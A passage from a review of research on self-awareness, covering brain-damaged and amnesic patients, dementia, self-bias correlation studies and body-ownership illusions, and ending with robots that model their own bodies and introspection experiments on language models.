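He is aware of some of his deficits and not of others. In a two-hour interview he described himself as a normal person with a bad memory, answered questions about his own thoughts sensibly and joked about them. But when he and two researchers rated his abilities on 43 questions, his answers differed from theirs by more than two points on eight. Five of those eight concerned memory, so although he knew his memory was poor, he did not grasp how serious the problem was.

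R denied that he had lost his sense of smell. While blindfolded, he sniffed a lemon and could not identify it. When the experimenter took off the blindfold, he said that he could smell it and explained that sight "makes things easier". R was partly aware of his amnesia but completely unaware that he had lost his sense of smell, which is further evidence that people don't have a single ability to know their own deficits.

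Philippi and colleagues conclude that his ability to reflect on his own mind is largely intact, but they base this mainly on the interview. They did not ask him to rate his confidence in each answer, as Fleming and colleagues did with their prefrontal patients, so he could have a similar problem that the interview did not reveal.

The results are strong evidence against the theory, associated with the neuroscientist Bud Craig, that the insula is necessary for all human awareness. In an earlier study, R could feel his heart when a drug made it beat hard. He lost this ability only when researchers numbed his skin, which fits the model of two pathways for heartbeat sensations. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues put his hand in water at 0 °C four times. He rated the pain at or near the maximum and pulled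 his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for healthy men.

Critics of the earlier heartbeat study objected that R still had some of his insula. Philippi and colleagues estimate that he had about 22 per cent of the left insula and none of the right. They reply that most of the remaining tissue looked abnormal on scans and that its activity was unrelated to activity in the regions a healthy insula works with. They also mention another patient who lost the whole insula on both sides and remained self-aware.

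That second patient is the best evidence in the reply. The scans of R came from a finger-tapping task, not a study designed to test the spared tissue, and a lack of measured connections can't prove that the tissue did nothing. Still, if the insula is essential to self-awareness, losing 90 per cent of it should at least seriously impair self-awareness.

The case against the medial prefrontal cortex is weaker, because part of it survived on the left. Philippi and colleagues accept that this region may help people remember new information about themselves, which would fit R's outdated self-description. They also say the results are compatible with theories that base self-awareness partly on the brainstem. Damasio, a member of the team, holds such a theory. R's case provides little support for it, however, because testing it would require a patient with brainstem damage, and R's brainstem is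 largely intact.

His brain may also have reorganised during the three decades before testing, although his carers informally reported that basic self-awareness seemed intact within two weeks of the illness. Philippi's team adds that if other regions could take over, the lost ones were never necessary. That is true in the sense that a brain can manage without them, but a healthy brain may still normally rely on them.

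### Limits of the evidence

The purest cases are rare, and doctors often see them only briefly. Pacella and colleagues note that an anarchic hand often recovers within days, so many reports list only the symptoms that someone happened to notice. Assessment also depends on stroke patients understanding and answering questions. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* cites evidence that researchers have underestimated anosognosia after damage to the left half of the brain, which often impairs language. Bodily self-awareness may therefore seem more closely linked to the right half than it is, partly because patients with damage there are easier to interview.

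Strokes and infections also rarely damage one function alone. All five of Invernizzi's patients had neglect as well as somatoparaphrenia, and *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* lists at least four cortical regions that researchers have proposed as its source. Large lesions are less of a problem for interpretation when a function survives. R's normal sense of agency shows that a person can have one without most of the insula, whatever other damage he had.

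Patients' statements about themselves may be confabulations, false accounts that the speaker believes. R's claim to smell the lemon is an example, and a patient who says that her arm is her niece's may be explaining an odd feeling rather than describing it. Tests that don't rely on explanations, such as whether a patient wipes off a mark or reacts to a threat, therefore deserve more weight than interviews.

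Finally, nearly all these patients developed normally and lost a function as adults, so their cases can't show whether higher functions need lower ones only during development. R, for example, had his insula throughout childhood. Philippi and colleagues point to children born with almost no cortex who show emotions and, in the researchers' view, a basic form of self-awareness. But observers have to infer this from the children's behaviour, which is more direct evidence of responsiveness than of self-awareness.

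## Patients who lose autobiographical memory

Patient R had a stable but outdated view of his own character, despite severe amnesia. Researchers have studied self-knowledge more closely in other people with amnesia by comparing how they describe themselves with how relatives and partners describe them. These comparisons help show how much a person's awareness of who they are depends on remembering what they have done.

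### How people remember their own lives

The psychologist Endel Tulving argued that episodic memory and factual knowledge come with different kinds of awareness. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, describe remembering an event as mentally travelling back in time to relive it, with an awareness that Tulving called autonoetic consciousness. Gardiner (2001), in *Episodic memory and autonoetic consciousness*, contrasts this with noetic consciousness, in which the past feels only familiar or known. For example, someone may know from photographs that she went to a wedding as a child without reliving any of it.

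Tulving held that a person can't have an episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of herself as someone who was there. If so, episodic memory requires self-awareness, but self-awareness might not require episodic memory. In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, the philosopher De Brigard rejects Tulving's claim and doubts that autonoetic consciousness is a valid scientific concept. Researchers mostly detect it by asking people whether they "remember" something or just "know" it.

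Martin Conway proposed that people rebuild a past event from stored knowledge each time they remember it, guided by their current goals and their beliefs about themselves. This knowledge ranges from general to specific. *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud* gives the examples of believing that one had a happy childhood and, more specifically, remembering childhood summers in Viareggio in general. A memory of one afternoon on the beach would be more specific still. Suppose a woman who believes she is an impatient cook is deciding whether to hold a dinner party. Her goal and her belief would lead her to think of past dinners, then one evening, and finally the smell of a burnt sauce.

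In Conway's theory, remembered events also support beliefs about oneself. Someone who lost her episodic memories might therefore keep her beliefs about herself but have less to support them.

### Knowing one's character without remembering one's past

There are two main theories of how someone knows that she is impatient. She might infer it from memories of snapping at people in queues, or she might recall a summary formed long ago. Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus tested this in healthy people. Deciding whether a trait word described them did not make people any quicker to recall an occasion when they had shown that trait. They had apparently decided without recalling such occasions, but the test may have been too insensitive to detect brief recall. People who have no such memories provide a better test.

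A motorcycle accident in 1981 left K.C. unable to recall anything he had ever done. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he lost nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain but kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. Tulving reported in 1993 that he had asked K.C. twice how well a list of trait words described him. K.C.'s answers matched each other 78 per cent of the time and matched his mother's ratings of him 73 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers would agree by chance, since K.C. and his mother might both call him kind just because most people would give that answer.

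*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) compared a patient's ratings with those of healthy people. W.J., an 18-year-old student, hit her head in a fall and could not remember events from the previous six or seven months, including all her time at college. She still knew which classes she had taken and who her friends were. Five days after the fall, the researchers gave her 24 cue words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked her to recall a related event from the last six months for each. She recalled none, while three healthy students recalled events for 96 per cent of the cues.

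W.J. then rated how well 80 trait words had described her since she arrived at college, on a scale from "not at all" to "definitely". She repeated the ratings four weeks later, after her memories had returned. Her boyfriend also rated her, and two other couples did the same for comparison.

Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, used a similar method with D.B., a 78-year-old man whose brain had been deprived of oxygen when his heart stopped. He could not recall any event from his life and, unlike K.C., had also forgotten many facts. He knew which high school he had attended but not the year he was born, and he said that British explorers had discovered America around 1812. He correctly answered 42 per cent of questions about facts from his own life, compared with 92 per cent for two healthy people of about his age. D.B. and his daughter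 each rated themselves and each other on 60 traits.

| Ratings compared | Correlation for patient | Correlation for healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| W.J. of herself, during and after amnesia | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| W.J. and her boyfriend, of W.J. | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D.B. of himself, a week apart | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| D.B. and his daughter, of D.B. | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| D.B. and his daughter, of the daughter | 0.23 | 0.61 |

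W.J. and D.B. described their own personalities about as consistently as healthy people did, and their descriptions agreed about as well with those of someone who knew them. They did more than choose flattering words. W.J. accepted 19 unflattering descriptions, such as "boring". D.B.'s ratings matched his daughter's ratings of him much better than they matched the healthy participants' children's ratings of their own parents (0.30).

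W.J. still remembered some events from before college, so she may have been describing herself as she was in high school. To check, Klein and colleagues also had her rate her high-school self while she was amnesic. Those ratings correlated 0.53 with her later ratings of her college self, compared with 0.74 for the college ratings she made while amnesic. But the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance which correlation will be higher, so this is weak evidence that she knew how college had changed her.

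D.B.'s ratings don't have this problem, since he couldn't recall events from any period. Klein and colleagues suggest that knowledge of one's own traits may be separate from both episodic and semantic memory, though they accept that it could be a specialised part of semantic memory. D.B.'s poor knowledge of his daughter supports the idea that he had retained knowledge specifically about himself.

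Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) argue in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that amnesic patients may instead work out their traits through introspection. A man rating himself can notice how he feels and behaves during the test, but he can't observe his daughter in the same way. If patients do rate themselves this way, their accuracy is evidence of present self-awareness but not of a surviving store of self-knowledge. This explanation works less well for patients who accurately describe the people they used to be.

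### Outdated and uncertain self-knowledge

*Who Are You?* describes seven patients with severe amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus. They filled in a personality questionnaire repeatedly over a year. Their answers were stable but differed from their caregivers' answers about them. The differences shrank when the caregivers described what the patients had been like before their injuries. If the patients had been relying on introspection, they should have described themselves as they were after their injuries.

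K.C. apparently did better at updating his view of himself, which changed when he went from being an outgoing thrill-seeker to a quiet, reserved man. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, a reply to critics of the model, explains such differences by the state of a patient's semantic memory. It contrasts K.C. with K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who had great difficulty adding to her semantic memory and did not update her view of her own traits. On this explanation, K.C. could learn that he had become reserved as one learns that a neighbour has moved house, without remembering any occasion that showed it.

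The explanation fits the seven patients, who had trouble forming new memories of any kind. K.C. is harder to explain, because he also had severe difficulty learning after his accident, and keeping old facts is different from learning new ones. In other experiments, he learned some new facts after a great deal of repetition. He might have had that much repetition from years of hearing his family describe him.

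Even accurate self-knowledge may lack detail. Grilli and Verfaellie argue in *Personal semantic memory* that personal semantic memory has several parts that depend on different processes. Facts tied to a time and place, such as having played sports at school, partly depend on the medial temporal lobes, though less than episodic memories do. When people with amnesia describe themselves and support each description with memories, they offer fewer personal facts than healthy people. The shortfall is greater for traits than for roles such as being a parent. A patient may therefore correctly describe himself as generous but struggle to explain why he thinks so.

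Trait knowledge can also fail. Wank, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Autobiographical memory unknown*, describe a man whose strokes destroyed much of his medial temporal lobes on both sides. He had lost his memory of both events and facts from his life, and he was poor at judging his own traits, both current and from before the strokes. He still understood the trait words and could rate another person accurately. D.B., by contrast, knew his own traits well but his daughter's poorly. Together, the two cases suggest a double dissociation between knowing one's own character and knowing someone else's. The evidence is tentative because different researchers tested the two men, and D.B. rated only one other person.

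Wank's patient is also evidence against the claim that trait knowledge doesn't depend on the medial temporal lobes. Wank and colleagues suggest that these regions help store and retrieve self-knowledge tied to particular times and places. Perhaps some people rely on this kind of knowledge more than others when they judge their traits, which would explain why similar damage has different effects.

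Another patient, S.G., lost memories of his past after his brain was deprived of oxygen. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports that he was less certain of his traits than other people were of theirs. Healthy people remember a trait word better after considering whether it describes them than after considering whether it describes someone else, but S.G. showed no sign of this advantage. However, someone could describe himself correctly and still doubt his answers because he can't recall events that confirm them.

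In nearly all these cases, episodic memory is worse than trait knowledge. Klein and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that someone who remembered her past perfectly well but couldn't say what she was like would be stronger evidence that the two are separate. *Memory and Self* describes a patient who comes fairly close, a 44-year-old teacher with brain damage from encephalitis. She kept her autobiographical memories but no longer seemed to know who Mozart or Stalin was. Her case separates memory of one's own life from knowledge of the world, but not from knowledge of one's own character.

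### People who have never relived their past

Some people apparently grow up without being able to relive past events. In 2015 Daniela Palombo and colleagues described three healthy adults who reported having had this difficulty all their lives. They knew facts about their pasts, led ordinary lives and did well on most tests of thinking and memory, though they had some trouble with visual memory.

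*Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes a 60-year-old military veteran with the same complaint. He had learned much of what he knew about his past from family and friends. He came to a memory clinic after arguments made him worry that he had dementia, but he scored 95 out of 100 on a test of cognition. A scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet below his right eye socket, and he had no memory of how it got there. The pellet may be unrelated to his memory, but it makes him a less convincing example of a lifelong difference in a healthy brain.

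Studying people who report a lifelong difficulty reliving events can help show whether someone needs to relive events while growing up to develop a view of who they are. Studying adults with new brain damage can't answer this question. People with the lifelong difficulty seem to have developed such a view without reliving events. The main doubt is whether the difficulty is lifelong, since the evidence is mostly their own account of a past they remember poorly. They may have relived events as children and forgotten doing so.

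### Dementia

Alzheimer's disease affects several functions at once, so it separates them less clearly than a small injury might, but it can show which tend to fail first. Mograbi and colleagues report that people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's relive their past less fully and with less emotion, but usually still know their personal history. The pattern may begin earlier, in mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes Alzheimer's. *Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)*, a review of 21 studies, found that episodic autobiographical memory was impaired but that results for personal facts were mixed.

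Body ownership and agency appear to last longer. In one study, everyone with moderate Alzheimer's and a quarter of those with severe disease could point to parts of their body, such as an elbow, when asked. People with severe disease also use "I" and "me" correctly. But a patient could point to her elbow without feeling that it was hers, or fail only because she no longer understood the word. The evidence for agency comes largely from watching patients pursue goals and express wishes, which they could do even if their sense of causing their movements was altered. Mograbi and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined body ownership in Alzheimer's. A simplified version of the moving-hand experiment would test both functions better.

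Many people with dementia have an outdated picture of themselves, which researchers call a "petrified self". For example, a retired accountant may insist that he can manage the household's money because he could ten years ago. He may forget his mistakes before they change this belief. Such forgetting is one explanation for anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own impairment, in Alzheimer's.

Such a person may still register his mistakes as he makes them. People with dementia persist longer at tasks when succeeding than when failing, and they spend more time studying harder material. They therefore seem to monitor their performance as they work, at least implicitly, even when their overall opinion of their abilities is wrong. Their awareness also depends on what they are judging. In a study that compared patients' answers with their carers', people with moderate Alzheimer's were less aware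 of their cognitive problems than people with mild disease, but no less aware of their emotional state.

### What self-awareness in the present needs from memory

Episodic memory doesn't seem necessary for being aware of oneself in the present. D.B. remembered nothing he had done, yet Klein and colleagues judged that he still had a sense of agency and ownership and could reflect on his own mental states. They based this on his general behaviour, not on specific tests. Patient R did have such tests, and also kept a normal sense of agency. BG scored normally on verbal memory tests, but her left hand acted against her will. Memory and control of the body can evidently fail separately, though the body may influence memory. *Personal Memories and Bodily-Cues Influence Our Sense of Self* (Bréchet, 2022) reviews experiments in which people remembered events less well if they had experienced them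 as if from outside their bodies.

Losing episodic memory may have more effect on the sense of continuing through time. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2002 that some severe amnesia disrupts the feeling of being connected to one's earlier self. *Sameness and the self*, published later, cites evidence that amnesic patients still have a sense of being the same person, perhaps because they still know their traits and facts about themselves. Both could be true, because a man may be sure that he is the boy in an old photograph without feeling any connection to the day it was taken.

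Personal semantic memory matters more for describing oneself accurately, but a person can notice that she is hungry without knowing whether she is impatient. Wank's patient had lost much of this knowledge and could still access his idea of himself in various ways. He retained some of the knowledge, however, and self-recognition, at least, seems to need some.

K.C., W.J. and D.B. could also hold information in mind for a short time. D.B., for example, could repeat six digits. Their cases therefore can't show whether self-awareness would survive the loss of this ability as well. It might not, because even the thought "I am hungry" takes a moment, and a person who lost the beginning before reaching the end might never complete it.

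## Studies that measure several functions in the same people

Patients can show that one function survives the loss of another, but very few people have such selective damage. In healthy people, researchers can test whether those who are good at one function are also good at the others. If a single ability produced all six functions, someone who senses their heartbeat precisely should usually also be good at telling their own movements from someone else's and at knowing when their memory has failed. Confidence judgements on different subjects correlate somewhat, as described earlier, but they all belong to one function.

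Researchers have mostly compared two or three measures at a time. Many have studied self-bias, the advantage people show for material linked to themselves. For example, people usually find their own name in a list faster than a friend's.

### Self-bias in attention, perception and memory

Nijhof, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence for a common self-bias across cognitive domains*, measured self-bias in attention and perception. Their attention task used the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one item in a rapid stream often miss another that follows 200 to 500 milliseconds later. Participants saw 15 names at about ten a second. They had to report the one white name and say whether a particular black name had appeared. The blink was smaller when the black name was their own than when it belonged to someone close to them or to a stranger.

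In the perception task, participants learned to pair a circle, a square and a triangle with the same three names. A shape and a name then appeared together for a tenth of a second, and participants judged whether the two matched. In the laboratory, they took an average of 550 ms to confirm a correct pair with their own name, 571 ms with the close person's and 589 ms with the stranger's.

Both biases were clear, but people with a large bias in one task did not tend to have a large bias in the other. Among the 54 people who completed both tasks in the laboratory, the correlation was 0.03. Nijhof and colleagues then repeated the study online. Across all 104 people, the correlation was −0.12, which was not significant, whereas a common bias predicts a positive correlation.

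Amodeo, Wiersema and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of self-bias measures across cognitive domains*, added a memory task. Their 99 participants did a similar matching task and searched for a name among others on a screen. For the memory task, they either judged how well adjectives described themselves, a close friend or Harry Potter, or counted the syllables. A surprise test then measured how confidently they recognised the adjectives among 120 new ones. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with a larger bias in one task tended to have a larger bias in the other.

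| Biases compared | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and attention | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| Attention and perception | 0.22 | 0.030 |
| Memory and perception | −0.05 | 0.649 |

The evidence for a link between attention and perception is weak, because a p-value of 0.030 would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. The evidence for a link between memory and attention is more convincing. Amodeo and colleagues suggest that attention may drive the bias in both tasks, or that both require people to think about themselves more explicitly than the matching task does.

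Self-bias can also vary within a single kind of task. Kim and Florack (2021), in *Immediate self-information is prioritized over expanded self-information*, had people match shapes to labels such as "myself" and "stranger", or "right now" and "in a year". People's biases were fairly stable over four months, but the different biases did not consistently correlate. Pronizius, Bukowski and Lamm, in *Comparing Self-Other Distinction Across Motor, Cognitive, and Affective Domains*, similarly conclude that people have no single general ability to distinguish themselves from others.

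None of these tasks measured agency, body ownership, interoception or knowledge boundaries. Responding to one's own name is close to self-recognition, and judging whether "generous" describes oneself draws on personal semantic memory, but the memory test used words people had just read rather than events from their lives.

A bias is also different from an ability, so a man who finds his name unusually fast is not necessarily better at recognising himself. Golubickis and Macrae argue in *Self Prioritization Reconsidered* that people's advantage in processing arbitrary material linked to themselves depends on the task and comes from ordinary cognitive processes. If they are right, we can learn little about how self-awareness is organised from weak correlations between these biases.

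### Correlations hidden by unreliable tests

Unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are, as explained earlier. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.5. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is:

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25

These figures are realistic. In *A multiverse assessment of the reliability of the self-matching task*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed 42 datasets from 2,250 people and found that even the better scoring methods for the matching task had reliabilities of only about 0.5. The table gives the approximate chance that a study would find a significant correlation (p below 0.05) if the expected correlation were 0.25.

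| People tested | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 288 | 99% |

A study of 50 people would therefore miss this correlation more than half the time. A null result counts against a common ability only if the study could have detected the correlation that such an ability would produce.

Unreliable measurement can't explain Nijhof and colleagues' result. Their online participants repeated both tasks a week later, which gave reliabilities of 0.53 for the blink and 0.69 for matching. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 should have appeared as about 0.30. The observed correlation in 104 people was −0.12, and its margin of error runs from roughly −0.31 to 0.07, which excludes 0.30. The two biases could still be weakly related.

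Amodeo and colleagues' finding that memory and perception were not correlated is less secure. They did not test anyone twice, so the reliability of their memory score is unknown. They would probably have detected a true correlation of 0.5 if the reliability was 0.5, but if it was only 0.2, the observed correlation would have been about 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero in 99 people.

*How selves differ within and across cognitive domains* (Perrykkad and Hohwy, 2022) compared self-bias with people's conscious beliefs about themselves in 288 participants. They did the matching task and completed two questionnaires about how clear, stable and consistent their view of themselves was. The questionnaires agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.86, ignoring its sign), and the speed and accuracy versions of self-bias agreed less closely (0.45). But neither version of self-bias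 correlated significantly with either questionnaire, and the data were 11 to 13 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one.

This null result also holds up, because the study had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.2. If the matching task had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaires about 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.3. However, the questionnaires measure how settled people feel about who they are, not whether they are right. Patient R, who had a stable but outdated view of himself, would probably have scored high on them.

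### Heartbeats and the rubber hand illusion

Interoception and body ownership can be compared more directly, since both are among the six functions. *Just a heartbeat away from one's body* (2011), by Manos Tsakiris and colleagues, found the link mentioned earlier between poor heartbeat counting and a stronger rubber hand illusion, both in people's ratings and in proprioceptive drift. A shared ability would predict this if resisting a fake hand is a sign of good body ownership. But the illusion depends on combining sight and touch, so feeling it strongly could equally be a sign that body ownership is working well.

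Later studies have mostly failed to find the link. Yamagata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the relationship between illusory hand ownership induced by visuotactile synchrony*, searched 93 articles that cited the original study and found no rigorous replication of its ownership result. They also analysed their own data from 50 people and Horváth and colleagues' data from 58. Heartbeat accuracy explained about 1 per cent of the variation in susceptibility to the illusion in the first group and 2 per cent in the second. In both groups, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the original, with wide uncertainty.

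Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida (2024), in *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion*, list several other failures to replicate. In their own study, they tested 20 people with the brush-stroke version and another 20 with the moving version. In both groups, ownership did not differ significantly between people with high and low heartbeat accuracy. In the moving version, however, people who reported noticing their bodies more felt more ownership. This fits the earlier distinction between how accurately people sense their bodies and how much they attend to them, but the result needs testing in a larger sample.

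The reliability problem makes these null results inconclusive. In Yamagata and colleagues' analysis, accuracy could plausibly have explained up to 10 per cent of the variation in one group and 25 per cent in the other, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.5. Only 12 of their 50 participants clearly experienced the illusion, perhaps because they put thick knitted gloves on both hands. Both studies also relied on heartbeat counting, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The original finding lacks good support, but a moderate link between the two functions remains possible.

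*Impact of Cardiac Interoception on the Self-Prioritization Effect* compared self-bias in the matching task at different phases of the heartbeat, without using heartbeat counting, and found no significant difference in 36 people. The experiment tested whether the heartbeat itself influences self-bias, not whether people who sense their heartbeats well have a stronger bias.

*Interoceptive Awareness Is Negatively Related to the Exteroceptive Manipulation of Bodily Self-Location* (Bekrater-Bodmann, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that people with higher interoceptive awareness are less prone to illusions that shift their sense of location away from their bodies. This does not replicate the 2011 result, because feeling located somewhere else is different from feeling that another body is one's own.

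### Ownership, location and agency in questionnaires

Researchers can also look for separate functions in the answers to one questionnaire. In *What is embodiment?* (2008), Matthew Longo and colleagues gave people the rubber hand illusion and asked them to rate 27 statements about it. They used principal components analysis to find sets of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. One set concerned the feeling that the rubber hand was part of the body. When they analysed that set further, it divided into ownership (the rubber hand is mine), location (my hand is where the rubber hand is) and agency (I could move the rubber hand).

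This supports treating the three as distinct, but they were all parts of one larger component, so people who agreed with the statements about ownership also tended to agree with those about agency. The result also depends on which statements the researchers wrote, because several similar statements about control will probably form a group whether or not control is a separate function. Participants also kept still, so they were rating whether they felt able to move the hand, not whether they had moved it.

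Kaneno and colleagues found a similar connection between ownership and agency. They scored each by how much higher people's ratings were when the real and rubber hands were stimulated or moved in sync than when they were out of sync. The two scores correlated at 0.58 with brush strokes, 0.65 with active movement and 0.47 with passive movement. With brush strokes, most people denied controlling the rubber hand, but those with higher ownership scores still tended to have higher agency scores. The correlations may just reflect that some people more readily feel, or report, any part of the illusion. They are also imprecise, because each came from 20 people or fewer.

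The correlations are compatible with the double dissociation between ownership and agency in the moving-hand experiments. People who feel strong ownership may tend to feel strong agency, even though an experimenter can change one feeling and leave the other largely intact. Similarly, taller people tend to weigh more, but an adult can gain weight without growing taller.

### Effects of the body on memory and beliefs about oneself

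Some experiments have changed how people experience their bodies to see whether their memories change too. The best-known is *Out-of-body–induced hippocampal amnesia* (2014), by Loretxu Bergouignan and colleagues. As Bréchet describes it, they used virtual reality to make people experience real events either from inside their own bodies or as if from outside them. People later recalled the out-of-body events less well and showed less activity in the hippocampus for them.

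The out-of-body condition changed several things at once, including the viewpoint and how strange the experience was. People might remember less of a conversation simply because seeming to float across the room distracted them. Bréchet and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the first-person view and varying whether participants could see their own bodies in a virtual scene. Participants recognised the scenes better if they had seen their bodies in them. This makes an odd viewpoint a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, though seeing one's body differs from feeling that it is one's own.

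Pawel Tacikowski and colleagues changed ownership more directly by giving people the illusion that they had swapped bodies with a friend. Participants then rated their own personalities as more like the friend's. Their memory was worse when their self-view did not fit the new body, and those who adjusted their self-view more remembered better. Body ownership therefore seems able to influence both personal semantic memory and memory for new material. But participants knew whose body they were meant to have, so some may have changed their answers to suit the situation.

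Perrykkad and Hohwy also cite Krol and colleagues, who found that people with a less clear view of themselves were more susceptible to the rubber hand and body-swap illusions. A general tendency to agree with statements about unusual experiences could contribute to this link, since people report both their self-view and their illusions on questionnaires.

All of these links could exist without a single underlying ability. If changing the body changes memory, the two functions interact, but one may still work without the other.

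### Shared brain regions

Bréchet and colleagues pooled brain imaging studies and found that regions involved in feeling located in one's body and seeing from its viewpoint overlapped with regions for episodic autobiographical memory. The overlap was in the angular gyrus on both sides of the brain. They found no overlap with personal semantic memory, which fits the cases of patients who lost their episodic memories but kept an accurate view of their own character.

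*Linking bodily, environmental and mental states in the self* (2020), a broader meta-analysis by Pengmin Qin and colleagues, compared brain activity related to the inside of the body, the outer body and the mental self, such as thoughts about one's own character. The regions involved in processing the inner body, including the insula, were also active for the outer body, along with others. The mental self involved all of these and more. This fits Damasio and Mograbi's proposal that higher forms of self-awareness are built on bodily ones.

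The pattern is weaker evidence for a common ability than it may seem. A meta-analysis combines results from different people doing different tasks, so neighbouring regions with separate functions can look like one shared region. Even a region active in all three kinds of task may not be necessary for any of them. Patient R, for example, remained largely self-aware after losing most of his insula.

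## Tests on robots and language models

Engineers can build a machine with one of the six functions and leave out the other five, which nobody can do with a person. If the machine passes a test of that function, the test evidently doesn't require the others. Like results from monkeys, this is weak evidence about people, because a machine may work quite differently.

### Learned talk about selves

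Researchers judge most robots by what they do. Language models are harder to test because they answer questions about themselves in fluent English. Developers train them on human writing, in which people describe being hungry, forgetting names and changing their minds. A model can produce "I'm not sure I remember that" because people write it in similar conversations, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to doubt. Patients also make false statements about themselves, as R did when he claimed he could smell the lemon, but R had at least smelled lemons before his illness.

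*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also depend on the state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The model must not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier answers. Finally, the model must have registered internally that it is in the state, not just produced a word that the state made likely. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but fails the second requirement if it is only repeating its training.

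Language models can learn from human text how to talk about themselves. One way around this problem is to give a model a new characteristic that no human text could reveal. Lindsey describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make decisions using random weights for different attributes. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to count sunlight three times as heavily as rent. The models then reported their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

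Human writing could not have supplied those numbers. But training may have stored a description of the habit as well as the habit itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. Such a stored description would be closer to a person's knowledge that they are impatient, which is personal semantic memory, than to observation of their own thinking. In the experiments described below, Lindsey used another approach, changing a model's internal state directly and checking whether its answers changed too.

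### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged, starfish-like robot that worked out the structure of its own body. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) explains that the robot compared the results of its real movements with those of simulated ones. One part of its program chose which movement to try next, and another kept the simulated bodies that best predicted the outcome. After the robot lost a leg, it revised its model and found a new way to walk, according to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013).

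Lipson's group later built robots that learn such models from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), the robot detects damage by comparing its current prediction error with its earlier error. Suppose its model normally predicts the surface of its arm to within 5 millimetres, and the error jumps to 60. The program treats this as a sign that the body has changed, searches for the kind of change that would explain the new images, and updates the model from a few new observations.

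The group also tried the idea on other robots. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), they replaced a walking robot's right hind leg with a damaged one. The robot retrained its model until the predicted movements matched those it estimated from its own camera. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), they bent part of a robot arm, and retraining made the predicted shape match the real one again.

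These robots have useful knowledge of their bodies, but the same method would work on any machine. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) calls self-modelling an extension of system identification, in which engineers infer how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. An engineer could fit such a model to a crane without feeling that the crane was part of her body. Some robots recover from damage without a self-model, by searching for movements that still work.

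An accurate body model isn't enough for ownership in people either. In people with body integrity dysphoria, the brain presumably predicts the unwanted limb's movements well, yet the limb doesn't feel like their own. To test for more than prediction, researchers would need to check whether a robot treats its own arm differently from another arm it can predict and control equally well.

Reviewers disagree about how much progress robots have made toward a sense of self. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, describe robots that learn to distinguish themselves from other things by touching themselves or watching their own movements. They suggest that layers of predictive models can generate the main features of a self, but note that few robots have a full artificial skin to mark where the body ends. Li and colleagues think it is still unclear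 how to give a robot even a primitive sense of ownership and agency.

### Disowning a forced word

A test of agency in a language model can use the words it produces instead of limb movements. Some systems let a user write part of the model's reply, called a prefill, which the model then treats as its own earlier output. Lindsey used prefills to test something like agency in Claude models, which his employer, Anthropic, develops. He gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

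The model might simply have noticed that "bread" didn't fit the sentence. To test this, Lindsey used concept injection. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, when it was asked to talk about bread. He then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents bread, and added this pattern to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before it reached the forced word. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect.

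This resembles the comparator model of agency, with the injected pattern acting as a false copy of the command. A planted idea made a forced result seem intended, as in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the word "swan".

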